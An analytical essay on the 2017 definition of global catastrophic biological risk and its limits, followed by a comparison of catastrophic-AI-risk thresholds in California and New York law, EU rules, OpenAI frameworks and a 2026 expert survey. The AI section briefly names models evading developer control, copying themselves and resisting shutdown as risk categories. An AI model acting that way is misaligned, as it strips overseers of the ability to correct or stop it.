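# The working definition of global catastrophic biological risk and its use in defining catastrophic AI risk

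## What the 2017 definition says and why it was written

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is a possible biological event that could cause sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster beyond the combined ability of governments and companies to control. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and disasters, published the first working definition of the term in summer 2017. Thirteen of the Center's staff wrote the article, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero, Adalja and colleagues, 2017), for the Center's own journal, *Health Security*. They called the definition a working one because they wanted people to correct it, and the same issue carried ten commentaries by invited outsiders.

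The Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker, funded the project. It gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million at the start of 2017, its largest biosecurity grant up to then, according to the Center's *2017 Annual Report* (2017). Jaime Yassif of Open Philanthropy wrote one of the ten commentaries.

People who draft AI laws, company safety policies and research agendas now face a similar problem in deciding which possible harms count as catastrophic. Nobody has documented an AI law or company policy modeled on the 2017 definition, so anyone who applies it to AI is trying out a method without a precedent to follow.

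GCBRs are a type of global catastrophic risk (GCR), an event that could severely harm humanity worldwide. Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are the usual examples. Existential risk is a narrower category that covers only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

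Researchers have never agreed on how much harm a risk must threaten to count as a GCR. The older definitions that Schoch-Spana and colleagues cite set the threshold at tens to hundreds of millions of deaths, or at a change in humanity's long-term course. In *Components of global catastrophic risks*, the Global Challenges Foundation reports that some writers use a much higher threshold of more than 10 percent of humanity killed or seriously harmed, which today would be over 800 million people. The foundation doubts that a precise cut-off is possible or even meaningful.

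### The definition, clause by clause

The first of the definition's two sentences covers "those events in which biological agents" of any origin could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster", provided the disaster would exceed the "collective capability of national and international governments and the private sector". The second lists what would follow if nobody stopped it: great suffering, loss of life, and "sustained damage" to national governments, international relations, economies, social stability or global security.

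The definition covers agents that emerge or reemerge in nature, agents that someone creates and releases on purpose, and agents that escape after a laboratory has engineered them. It depends on an event's consequences, not on who is at fault. Read literally, it leaves out an obvious case, the escape of an old, unmodified virus from a laboratory freezer. The Center was working on that danger in the same year, with SARS and smallpox as its examples, so the omission looks like loose phrasing rather than a deliberate exclusion.

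The article does not fully explain the definition's three adjectives, "sudden", "extraordinary" and "widespread". "Extraordinary" has no measure attached. "Widespread" is weaker than the "global" in the name, though elsewhere the article refers to "world-reaching impacts on humanity". It also allows that a GCBR might strike some populations and spare others, as a pathogen aimed at particular genetic traits would. The definition requires the disaster to be "sudden", but a few paragraphs later the article says only that GCBRs are "most likely" to be sudden, novel and unresponsive to available vaccines and drugs. It is therefore unclear whether a slow-moving epidemic such as HIV/AIDS could qualify.

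The control criterion requires a disaster to exceed what all governments, international bodies and companies could manage together, so the collapse of one country's hospitals would not be enough. The classification also depends on the date, because the same virus might be uncontrollable in one decade and manageable in the next, once a vaccine exists. The 2017 paper gives no procedure for measuring collective capability, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it accurately before an emergency tests it.

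In the definition's list of consequences, "or" joins the five social goods, so damage to any one of them is enough. But "and" joins suffering, deaths and sustained damage, so read strictly, the definition requires all three. It was plainly not meant to require deaths on a large scale, because one of the paper's examples is an agent that damages human fertility across the world, which could shrink future generations without killing large numbers of people.

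The words "could" and "if unchecked" make the definition classify events by their potential. An outbreak that health workers stopped in its second week can still have been a GCBR in the making if it might have run out of control. Without this reading, the Center's hope of controlling GCBRs would be a contradiction, since nobody can control an event that is uncontrollable by definition.

An event's potential to cause a catastrophe is hard to observe. A narrow escape and a false alarm can look the same, and the authors concede that the information needed to tell whether a new outbreak could become a GCBR may not arrive until well after it has begun. Later users of the definition do not always keep the distinction between events that could lead to catastrophe and events that do. *For the Good of the Globe*, an ethics paper written after the COVID-19 pandemic, quotes the 2017 wording but omits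 the "could" when it describes GCBRs as "events leading to" such a disaster.

### What the authors add to it

After the definition, Schoch-Spana and colleagues list some defining characteristics of GCBRs. The central one is sustained, catastrophic damage to governments, international relations, economies, social stability or global security. An epidemic can kill a great many people and still not qualify if societies recover quickly. Schoch-Spana and colleagues therefore insist that not all pandemics are GCBRs, and they add that a GCBR need not be a pandemic. For example, an engineered crop disease that caused lasting famine could qualify without infecting any people.

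"Global Catastrophic Biological Risks: Toward a Working Definition" also sets no minimum number of deaths. Other working definitions had used absolute counts or a percentage of the population. The paper objects that some biological events could wreck societies without mass casualties, or do harm that is hard to count. Its wording is more tentative than later summaries suggest. The authors are "inclined to include" events with profound and lasting consequences even when millions of deaths are not expected.

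This is hard to reconcile with another sentence in the same article, where they call GCBRs a subset of GCRs. If a GCR must be able to kill tens of millions, a GCBR that kills few people cannot be one. The two statements are consistent only if low-death cases qualify as GCRs the other way, by altering humanity's long-term course.

The article gives three goals for work on these risks. The best outcome is to prevent GCBRs altogether. If that fails, the aim is to make a budding one controllable before it gets beyond containment. The last goal is to prevent "highly counterproductive responses" that could turn a manageable outbreak into an economic, civil or security catastrophe. This implies that some of the sustained damage in the definition may come from what frightened governments do, such as closing borders and banning trade, rather than from the pathogen.

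The 2017 paper says that lesser biological threats are far more common, that many have major and complex effects, and that they will remain the focus of much of the work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But the Center argues in its annual report that smaller outbreaks take a disproportionate share of attention because they happen often and make urgent demands. A shared name for the worst cases might help direct money and planning toward them.

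The term caught on faster than its exact definition. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines GCBRs as events "of tremendous scale that could cause severe damage to human civilization", perhaps threatening its long-term survival. By then Yassif had moved to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. The newer definition still covers potential harm but omits suddenness and the control criterion.

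### Why separate the tail at all

The head of a health department could reasonably ask why the category is needed when the worst events are so unlikely, and why preparing for likely events isn't enough. The fullest answer from 2017 is in the same issue of *Health Security*, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to quantify the risk of the rare, most severe outcomes.

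They sort biological threats into six loose and overlapping steps: incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophic risks and existential risks. They estimate how often the lower steps occur from historical records. The record they use has 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year, so they assign that rate to incidents, which kill at most tens of people. For biological warfare, they count 18 uses or possible uses by states in 85 years, or roughly a 20 percent chance per year, and halve it because many of those cases occurred during great-power wars. That gives a 10 percent yearly chance of an event, which kills tens to thousands. They put the yearly chance of a disaster, which kills thousands to tens of thousands, at 1 percent.

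Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely set a global catastrophic risk at 100 million deaths and an existential risk at total extinction. Because there are no recorded events at the top of this scale to count, they use indirect methods, including a power law.

In a power law, multiplying the size of an event by a fixed factor divides its frequency by a fixed factor, however large the event already is. With an assumed exponent of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is *x* to the power −0.5, or one over the square root of *x*. An attack therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of killing more than 100 people and a 1 in 100 chance of killing more than 10,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks about 3.2 times rarer, because 3.2 is roughly the square root of ten.

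But each such attack kills ten times as many people. Ten divided by 3.2 is about 3.2, so each tenfold band of severity adds about 3.2 times as many expected deaths as the band below it. More exactly, the band from *a* to 10*a* deaths contributes √(10*a*) − √*a* expected deaths per attack.

| Deaths in the attack | Chance of exceeding the lower figure | Expected deaths per attack from this band |
|---|---|---|
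| 1 to 10 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.32 | 6.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.032 | 68 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.0001 | 21,600 |

If the curve stopped at a billion deaths, the top band alone would account for 68 percent of expected deaths. A planner who believed this curve and wanted to save the most lives on average would spend most of their effort on attacks that will probably never happen.

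The authors call their estimates "initial guesses or rough order-of-magnitude approximations" and warn that the true risk could differ by many orders of magnitude. They add that models based on past data don't account for the spread of biotechnology, which could make severe attacks easier.

The exponent matters most, but it rests on little data. It matches an estimate in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which fits power laws to terrorist attacks since 1968. The estimated exponent for chemical and biological attacks is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2. It describes the frequency of attacks of exactly a given size, so one subtracts 1 to get the exponent for the chance of exceeding that size. The fit uses only 19 attacks and counts the injured along with the dead. The sarin gas attack in Tokyo accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties,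 and Clauset and colleagues note that the 5,012 figure is too high.

The conclusion reverses if the exponent is above 1. For deaths in terrorist attacks of every kind, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.38, which becomes 1.38 after the same subtraction. At that value, attacks with ten times as many deaths are 24 times rarer, and each band adds less than half the expected deaths of the one below, so common attacks would matter more than rare ones. Data on wars support the tail argument better. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an exponent of 0.41 from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997.

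The 0.5 curve predicts that about four of the 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents would have killed more than 100 people, but none did. Only one, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed anyone, and it killed five people. Part of the mismatch arises because Clauset and colleagues left out attacks that hurt no one. Including those attacks lowers the predicted number at every size by the same proportion, so the slope doesn't change. Counting only deaths might also change the slope.

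Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second argument depends on extinction. They put the cost of a century of better health systems worldwide at $250 billion and assume this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but extinction risk by only 1 percent. Reducing extinction risk still costs far less per year of life saved, at between 12 cents and $1,600, against $250,000 or more for the "disasters" on their scale. Nearly all of that advantage comes from counting about 10 million billion years of future human life. With future benefits discounted at 5 percent a year, their two more conservative models give $190,000 to $16 million per year of life saved, which is worse value than ordinary health care.

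The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that the pair offer little credible support for the extinction estimates and that power-law estimates of existential biological risk face substantial difficulties. His criticism concerns the probability of extinction, so it does much less to weaken the 2017 definition, which never required extinction. Justifying a separate category requires only the weaker claim that rare events may account for a large share of the expected harm, and the evidence for that is suggestive but little more.

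A power law makes a numerical border hard to justify. Clauset and colleagues stress that on such a curve there is no statistical difference in kind between small attacks and huge ones. The curve therefore has no point where catastrophes begin, and 100 million deaths is just a round number. If there is a real border, it has to depend on something other than the death count, such as whether anyone could have stopped the event and whether the damage would last.

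## How the definition separates catastrophes from lesser harms

In their 2017 article, Schoch-Spana and colleagues applied the definition to a set of cases, which are the best evidence of how well it can separate catastrophes from lesser harms without a death count. The article covers seven epidemics and attacks, some past and some imagined, and then sketches a few future technological threats, including an engineered disease of crops or livestock.

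| Case | Scale | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 H1N1 influenza | About 284,000 deaths | No | It did no lasting damage to society |
| H5N1 bird flu | Kills about half the people it infects, but rarely infects anyone | Could become one | It would have to spread easily between people and stay as lethal |
| HIV/AIDS | About 35 million deaths by 2017 | Depends on place and period | Rich countries have largely contained it, while sub-Saharan Africa suffered profound damage |
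| Black Death, 1347–1352 | 45 to 60 percent of people in affected areas died | Treated as an example | It changed European society for good |
| 1918 influenza | 20 to 50 million deaths | Many of the features, but falls short | The damage did not last |
| Anthrax attack on a major city | No estimate | Unclear | It could ruin a city without a lasting effect on humanity |
| Return of smallpox | Killed about 30 percent of those infected before eradication | Could become one | The outcome depends on how fast the world vaccinates and responds |
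| Engineered crop or livestock disease | No estimate | Could be one | It could cause lasting food shortages and famine |

### What decides a case

The 1918 influenza killed at least 70 times as many people as the 2009 pandemic and caused extreme disruption in the cities it struck. "Global Catastrophic Biological Risks: Toward a Working Definition" nevertheless stops short of calling it a GCBR, because its effects on governments, societies and economies did not last.

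The Black Death had lasting effects. Laborers became scarce and gained power over landowners, mobs attacked Jews and towns expelled them, and the church lost authority. Some of these changes were not damage, and the paper even mentions that the upheaval may have helped bring about the Renaissance. The case fits "lasting change" better than the definition's phrase, "sustained damage".

Together these two epidemics show that mass death is not enough to make an event a GCBR. They don't show that a GCBR can happen without mass death, because the one epidemic that the paper plainly treats as a GCBR also killed about half the people in the areas it reached. For a catastrophe with few deaths, the paper relies on imagined cases such as the fertility-damaging agent.

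A historian whom the Center interviewed for a later study pointed to a real example on a small scale in Hawaii, where syphilis reduced fertility for many generations and helped to depopulate the islands. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, one of the ten commentaries published with the definition, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues (2017) agree that deaths are probably not the best measure. They argue that a disease that disables people for years might do more harm than one that kills them, because the sick cannot work and need expensive care.

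The control criterion separates catastrophes from lesser harms only in combination with the test of sustained damage, because a virus can escape control without doing catastrophic damage. The 2009 influenza was not catastrophic, but it infected between 20 and 30 percent of the population, and Palmer and colleagues say that health systems failed to contain it, partly because they delivered vaccine poorly.

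Control also has to come in time. If H5N1 began to spread between people, governments and companies might well develop a vaccine, but Schoch-Spana and colleagues expect extraordinary damage in the meantime.

A pathogen can become a global catastrophic biological risk, or stop being one, as the world's defenses change. Plague has mostly stopped being one. In *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*, a follow-up study from the Center, Adalja, Watson and colleagues (2018) argue that antibiotics have severely limited bacteria's ability to cause a catastrophe on this scale. They call the 2017 plague outbreak in Madagascar a true emergency but attribute its spread to weak infrastructure rather than to any global pandemic risk.

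By contrast, more of the world is susceptible to smallpox now than in 1492, when only one hemisphere was. After 1492, smallpox, measles and other imported diseases reduced the population of the Americas by an estimated 90 percent over a century. Vaccination later eradicated smallpox, but routine vaccination then stopped, so almost nobody in either hemisphere is immune today.

Society can also become more fragile while medicine improves. According to the paper, a virus like the one of 1918 could become a GCBR today, since people travel more and businesses keep little stock in reserve. If enough workers stayed home, even the drinking water supply could be disrupted, because it depends on the electric grid.

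War and poverty also affect whether an outbreak becomes a GCBR. Adalja and colleagues say that the record cholera outbreak in Yemen in 2017 was not a GCBR, though the war made it much worse, and that similar conditions could make other outbreaks GCBRs. Barbeschi (2017), in *A Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Is Not Just About Biology*, places GCBRs at the intersection of biology and society, so on this view no pathogen is catastrophic in itself.

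The definition's dependence on context is realistic, but it leaves the category with few limits. Adalja and colleagues concede that any microbe could pose a GCBR "given the right context". A planner therefore also needs an estimate of which microbes are likely to encounter that context, and the definition doesn't provide one.

HIV/AIDS also shows that the definition is unclear about whether "collective capability" means what governments and companies could do if they tried or what they actually deliver. Drugs have turned a fatal infection into what some people consider a chronic condition, so HIV has been controllable for years in the first sense. But sub-Saharan Africa still had nearly 70 percent of the people living with HIV in 2017, and the epidemic had reportedly cut life expectancy there by several decades, so in the second sense HIV has been out of control across much of a continent.

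The paper doesn't choose between these readings. The word "capability" fits the first better, but under that reading, oddly, a disaster that rich countries could have stopped but didn't would not count as a GCBR, however much damage it did.

Palmer and colleagues complain that the paper proposing the working definition doesn't give firm verdicts. They trace this to a wider disagreement about global catastrophic risks, in which some researchers regard epidemics as the only historical examples and others say that epidemics don't qualify. They ask for more specific definitions of catastrophic outcomes and better ways of measuring the risk.

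"Global Catastrophic Biological Risks: Toward a Working Definition" defends its cases as prompts for thinking. That defense is fair for an anthrax attack on a whole city, which nobody has ever seen, but less convincing for the 1918 influenza and HIV, about which historians and epidemiologists have plenty of facts. To classify those two, the paper would need to decide what "sustained" and "capability" mean.

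### Whether a catastrophe has to be sudden

Palmer and colleagues also object to the word "sudden". They accept that a sudden attack is more likely to overwhelm defenses, but describe catastrophes that would be gradual or involve more than one event. A series of outbreaks, each modestly harmful, might together do enormous harm. An attacker might release several pathogens in different places, or combine a pathogen with a cyberattack. An agent might slowly degrade the health or the genes of a population, unnoticed until the harm was profound.

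The 2017 article's looser phrase, "most likely" to be sudden, leaves some room for such cases, and the Center's later work goes further. Adalja and colleagues quote the original definition, including the word "sudden", but they also discuss viruses that cause cancer or reduce birth rates, which could shrink the population over a long period. They note that a catastrophe caused by prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, would be slow almost by definition. A 2019 report from the Center offers HIV/AIDS as an example of a "slow onset" GCBR. The Center seems to have dropped the requirement of suddenness in practice without rewriting the definition.

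One reason to keep the word "sudden" is that it excludes diseases that kill steadily year after year. Malaria kills about half a million people a year, and by one hypothesis it has killed half of all the humans who ever lived. If malaria counted, the category would no longer be limited to rare events. But the control criterion might exclude malaria on its own, because drugs and protection against mosquitoes work where people can get them. If so, "sudden" adds little to the definition and rules out slow catastrophes that belong in it. The same problem arises with AI harms that build up gradually.

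### Recognizing a catastrophe in time

In another of the 2017 commentaries, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch points out that GCBRs "do not come with warning labels". He writes that if a single biological event kills 100 million people in the next 50 years, there is a good chance nobody will recognize its magnitude at the start.

Past outbreaks support him. In 2014, health workers in West Africa first mistook Ebola for cholera, which delayed the response by months. In 2009, early reports from Mexico led health authorities to fear that H1N1 might kill 100 million people or more, and it took about six months to establish that the virus was no deadlier than seasonal influenza.

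The paper also applies its definition in two ways. It judges H5N1 by what the virus could do, as the definition requires, but rejects the 2009 H1N1 virus because it did not turn out to be catastrophic. By the first standard, H1N1 was a plausible GCBR for its first few months, and a government that treated it as one then was using the definition correctly.

The requirement that damage be sustained makes the problem worse, because nobody can tell whether it has been met until years after the event. The definition is therefore close to useless for deciding when to take emergency action.

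"Global Catastrophic Biological Risks: Toward a Working Definition" seems to account for this, because it recommends studying the "drivers and conditions" that could start a catastrophe before any particular outbreak begins. Adalja and colleagues studied these for natural pathogens by reviewing the literature, interviewing more than 120 technical experts and holding a meeting in November 2017 to test their conclusions.

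They concluded that a pathogen capable of causing a GCBR would probably have most of these traits:

- It spreads efficiently between people, most likely through the air they breathe.
- It kills an appreciable share of those it infects, though the share need not be high. They put the figure for the 1918 influenza at 2.5 percent.
- Few people have any immunity to it, and it can evade the immune system.
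- No effective vaccine or drug is widely available.
- People can pass it on before they feel ill, or while their symptoms are mild.

Viruses that store their genes as RNA fit this description best, because they mutate quickly and no drug works against a broad range of them. The report named several groups of respiratory RNA viruses, including coronaviruses, as the most likely source of a GCBR-level threat. The COVID-19 pandemic, caused by a coronavirus, began at the end of the following year.

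This is good evidence that the method can usefully guide preparation, though SARS had already made coronaviruses a likely candidate. It doesn't show that the method can identify a GCBR, because the traits predict how far a disease will spread and how many people it may kill but are of little use in predicting whether the damage to society will last. Some participants thought human error and poor preparation would matter more than any property of the microbe.

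So the definition can guide action only indirectly. A government deciding which vaccines to fund can work from the list of traits without having to classify an outbreak. Palmer and colleagues similarly say that known drivers of risk can show where to intervene even without precise thresholds. But a health minister in the second week of an outbreak needs estimates of how fast the disease spreads and how often it kills, which neither the definition nor the list provides.

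### What other experts count as a catastrophe

The Center also interviewed other specialists to find out what they understood by the term. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) describes the 44 telephone interviews, held over six months in 2017. The interviewees came from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, including the life sciences, public health, security and the history of plagues. Most calls lasted 45 minutes to an hour, and pairs of researchers sorted the transcripts by theme.

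The experts had "no readily shared definition" of global catastrophic biological risk. Most named the 1918 influenza or the Black Death as examples. Some named dengue, malaria and HIV/AIDS, because these kill millions, even if not all at once. Others suggested SARS or the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which were far smaller.

Experts who worried about engineered pathogens often set a much higher threshold. They argued that humanity had adapted and moved on after every natural pandemic so far, so a GCBR would more likely come from a laboratory. By that standard, even the Black Death would not count as a GCBR. One interviewee set the threshold for an existential event at 5 billion deaths, but thought smaller death tolls still deserved attention because a large outbreak reaches them first.

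The study shows that the term "global catastrophic biological risk" had no settled meaning, so the Center was proposing a definition rather than recording existing usage. The interviewers described a GCR in general terms, as something that could affect the whole species or radically change the course of civilization, and then asked 44 people from 19 disciplines for their own definitions and examples of the biological kind. Unsurprisingly, the answers differed. Because people were asked for their own definitions, these differences don't show that experts rejected the Center's.

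Even the Center changed its wording. In the 2019 report, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues summarize a GCBR as a biological development that could harm the species as a whole or radically change the course of civilization. This summary omits both suddenness and the control criterion. They also advise advocates to use "pandemic" as a stand-in for GCBR, although the 2017 article explicitly distinguishes the two.

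Some interviewees had a more political objection, that the term sounded like a concern of rich countries and could seem to dismiss the infections already killing people in poorer ones. One worried it would look like a "boutique interest of the developed world".

Rewording the definition would not easily answer this criticism, because the category exists to separate rare catastrophes from common diseases, and poor countries bear most of the burden of those diseases. Many interviewees replied that the same clinics, laboratories and surveillance help with both. A minority disagreed. One contrasted preparing for a rainy day in Florida with preparing for a major hurricane, and feared that treating catastrophes as routine would leave preparation for them without the planning and money it needs.

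### COVID-19

COVID-19 was the first large test of the definition, and writers who applied it reached different answers. In the *GCRI Statement on the COVID-19 Pandemic*, published while the pandemic was still under way, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, concluded that both COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza could qualify under the 2017 test of sustained damage. It judged that COVID-19 did not qualify, and probably never would, under stricter definitions that require something like the death of a quarter of humanity or the collapse of civilization. GCRI's reading of the 2017 test was broader than the original one, under which the damage from the 1918 influenza did not count as sustained.

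Yassif and colleagues say that COVID-19 was not a GCBR. They count millions of deaths and trillions of dollars in losses from the pandemic, but their rival definition requires severe damage to human civilization, a threshold they describe as "extremely high". They call the pandemic a "warning shot" and expect an engineered pathogen to be more likely than a natural one to reach the threshold.

The Center appears to have come closest to a verdict of its own through the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which ranks countries by how prepared they are for epidemics. The Center helped create it, according to the GHS Index's *Other Resources* page, which presents the 2017 definition as background to the rankings. The GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19* also uses the phrase "warning shot". It describes GCBRs as risks of "unprecedented scale", with outcomes "orders of magnitude greater" than those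 of COVID-19.

Taken literally, that threshold is far higher than the one in the 2017 article. Tess Johnson's *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization figure of about 15 million excess deaths linked to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Two orders of magnitude more would be 1.5 billion deaths. The 1918 influenza killed at most about three times the COVID-19 figure, so it would fall far short. The Black Death could not qualify either if the scale has to be unprecedented, although the 2017 article used it to illustrate what GCBRs can do.

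Death counts also reappear in other work. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes, describes GCBR scenarios as mass-casualty events that could kill tens to hundreds of millions of people or more.

Much of the disagreement about COVID-19 is therefore about where to set the threshold. Under the 2017 wording, the pandemic was sudden and widespread, it caused great loss of life, and governments and companies failed to contain it. It is unclear whether the damage to economies, governments or international relations has been "sustained", and the 2017 article gives no minimum number of years.

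## How catastrophic AI risk is defined now

Most current definitions of catastrophic AI risk include a minimum number of casualties, which the 2017 definition did not. The minimums vary widely, from just over 50 people in a California law to 1 million deaths in a 2026 survey of experts.

### In law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and identifies them by whether their training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to great harm in a single incident. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss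 of it. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

An incident must match an item on the list as well as reach the numerical threshold. If a frontier model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and caused an explosion that killed 200 people, the accident would probably fall outside the definition. The law also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, however many people it harms, and from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

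Like the 2017 definition, SB 53 classifies risks by the harm they could cause. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and must summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law specifies only how large the harm must be, and each developer decides which model capabilities would make that harm likely enough to worry about.

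Developers must report actual incidents at a much lower threshold. They have 15 days to tell the state about any loss of control of a frontier model that injures or kills even one person. The figure of 50 therefore mainly affects what companies have to plan for.

The law's text does not explain why the figure is 50. An earlier draft analyzed by a California State Assembly committee set it at more than 100 people. The law requires state officials to review each year whether its definitions of frontier models and developers are still current, but it does not require them to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". Inflation will slowly lower the $1 billion threshold in real terms unless legislators amend it.

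New York eventually adopted the same thresholds as California. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally used the term "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts the 100-person threshold with California's 50. An amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

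The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. It also states that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. Without that exclusion, a cyberattack that frightened investors could quickly pass the $1 billion threshold. Lawmakers deliberately aligned the two texts, so the match is not independent evidence that 50 is the right threshold.

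The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and gives no casualty figure. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

In practice, companies narrow this down to a list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, covers four categories under the EU's Code of Practice and the California law: cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The last includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democracy, which may not cause any deaths. OpenAI is also least able to assess this category. It calls its approach exploratory and expects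 monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

The same document contains a version of California's threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. This version leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts. OpenAI's other main safety policy defines catastrophic risk differently, as OpenAI warns it may.

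That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), governs which models the company may develop and release. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The Johns Hopkins Center made a similar argument for naming GCBRs. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses the phrase "severe harm", but alongside its figure of 50 deaths.

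Size alone doesn't put a risk on OpenAI's main list. The company tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a path by which frontier AI would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for it.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario reaches the severe-harm threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
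- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's last criterion comes closer to the 2017 wording than anything in the other AI definitions. Schoch-Spana and colleagues required a disaster to be both sudden and beyond anyone's ability to control. OpenAI requires only one of two similar conditions, so a slow harm can qualify if nobody could repair it. This avoids the problem that "sudden" caused in the biological definition.

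The requirement of measurability, however, can keep a very severe risk off the main list. Three areas met all five criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear weapons did not, and OpenAI put them in a lower tier, along with capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The company notes in its newer framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Requiring measurability is sensible for a testing program, but it means that the choice of tracked risks depends partly on what OpenAI knows how to test.

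OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each tracked area. A model reaches Critical for biology if, for example, it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. OpenAI expects such a threat could kill millions, with "few available societal safeguards". This phrase resembles the control criterion, but OpenAI uses it to describe the danger, not as a test anyone has to apply.

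OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but was still applying it on September 1, when it judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not have to estimate how many people Astra might kill, because it had already used the casualty figure to choose which capabilities to test for.

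### A survey of 272 experts

The highest threshold comes from a research paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be by late 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

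Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 experts rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
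| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

In "business as usual", one of two futures the experts considered, governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 percent in this future. The highest averages were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. These two categories overlap, since AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong to both. Concentration of power was next, at 18 percent.

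In the other future, governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Five risks still stayed above 10 percent:

- dangerous capabilities (12 percent)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent)
- environmental harm (12 percent)
- inequality and unemployment (11 percent)
- concentration of power (11 percent)

All 24 remained at 5 percent or more. The researchers described this future only briefly, to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

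Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages behind the count of 18 are averages of what experts believe, not measured frequencies, and that 10 percent is just a convenient line for comparing risks. They warn that small changes in the severity scale could move individual risks across that line. The estimate for false information, one of the 18, was 12.8 percent, with a confidence interval from 8.9 to 18.1, so this risk could fall on either side of 10 percent even without a change of scale. The count also does not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same disaster could involve several risks.

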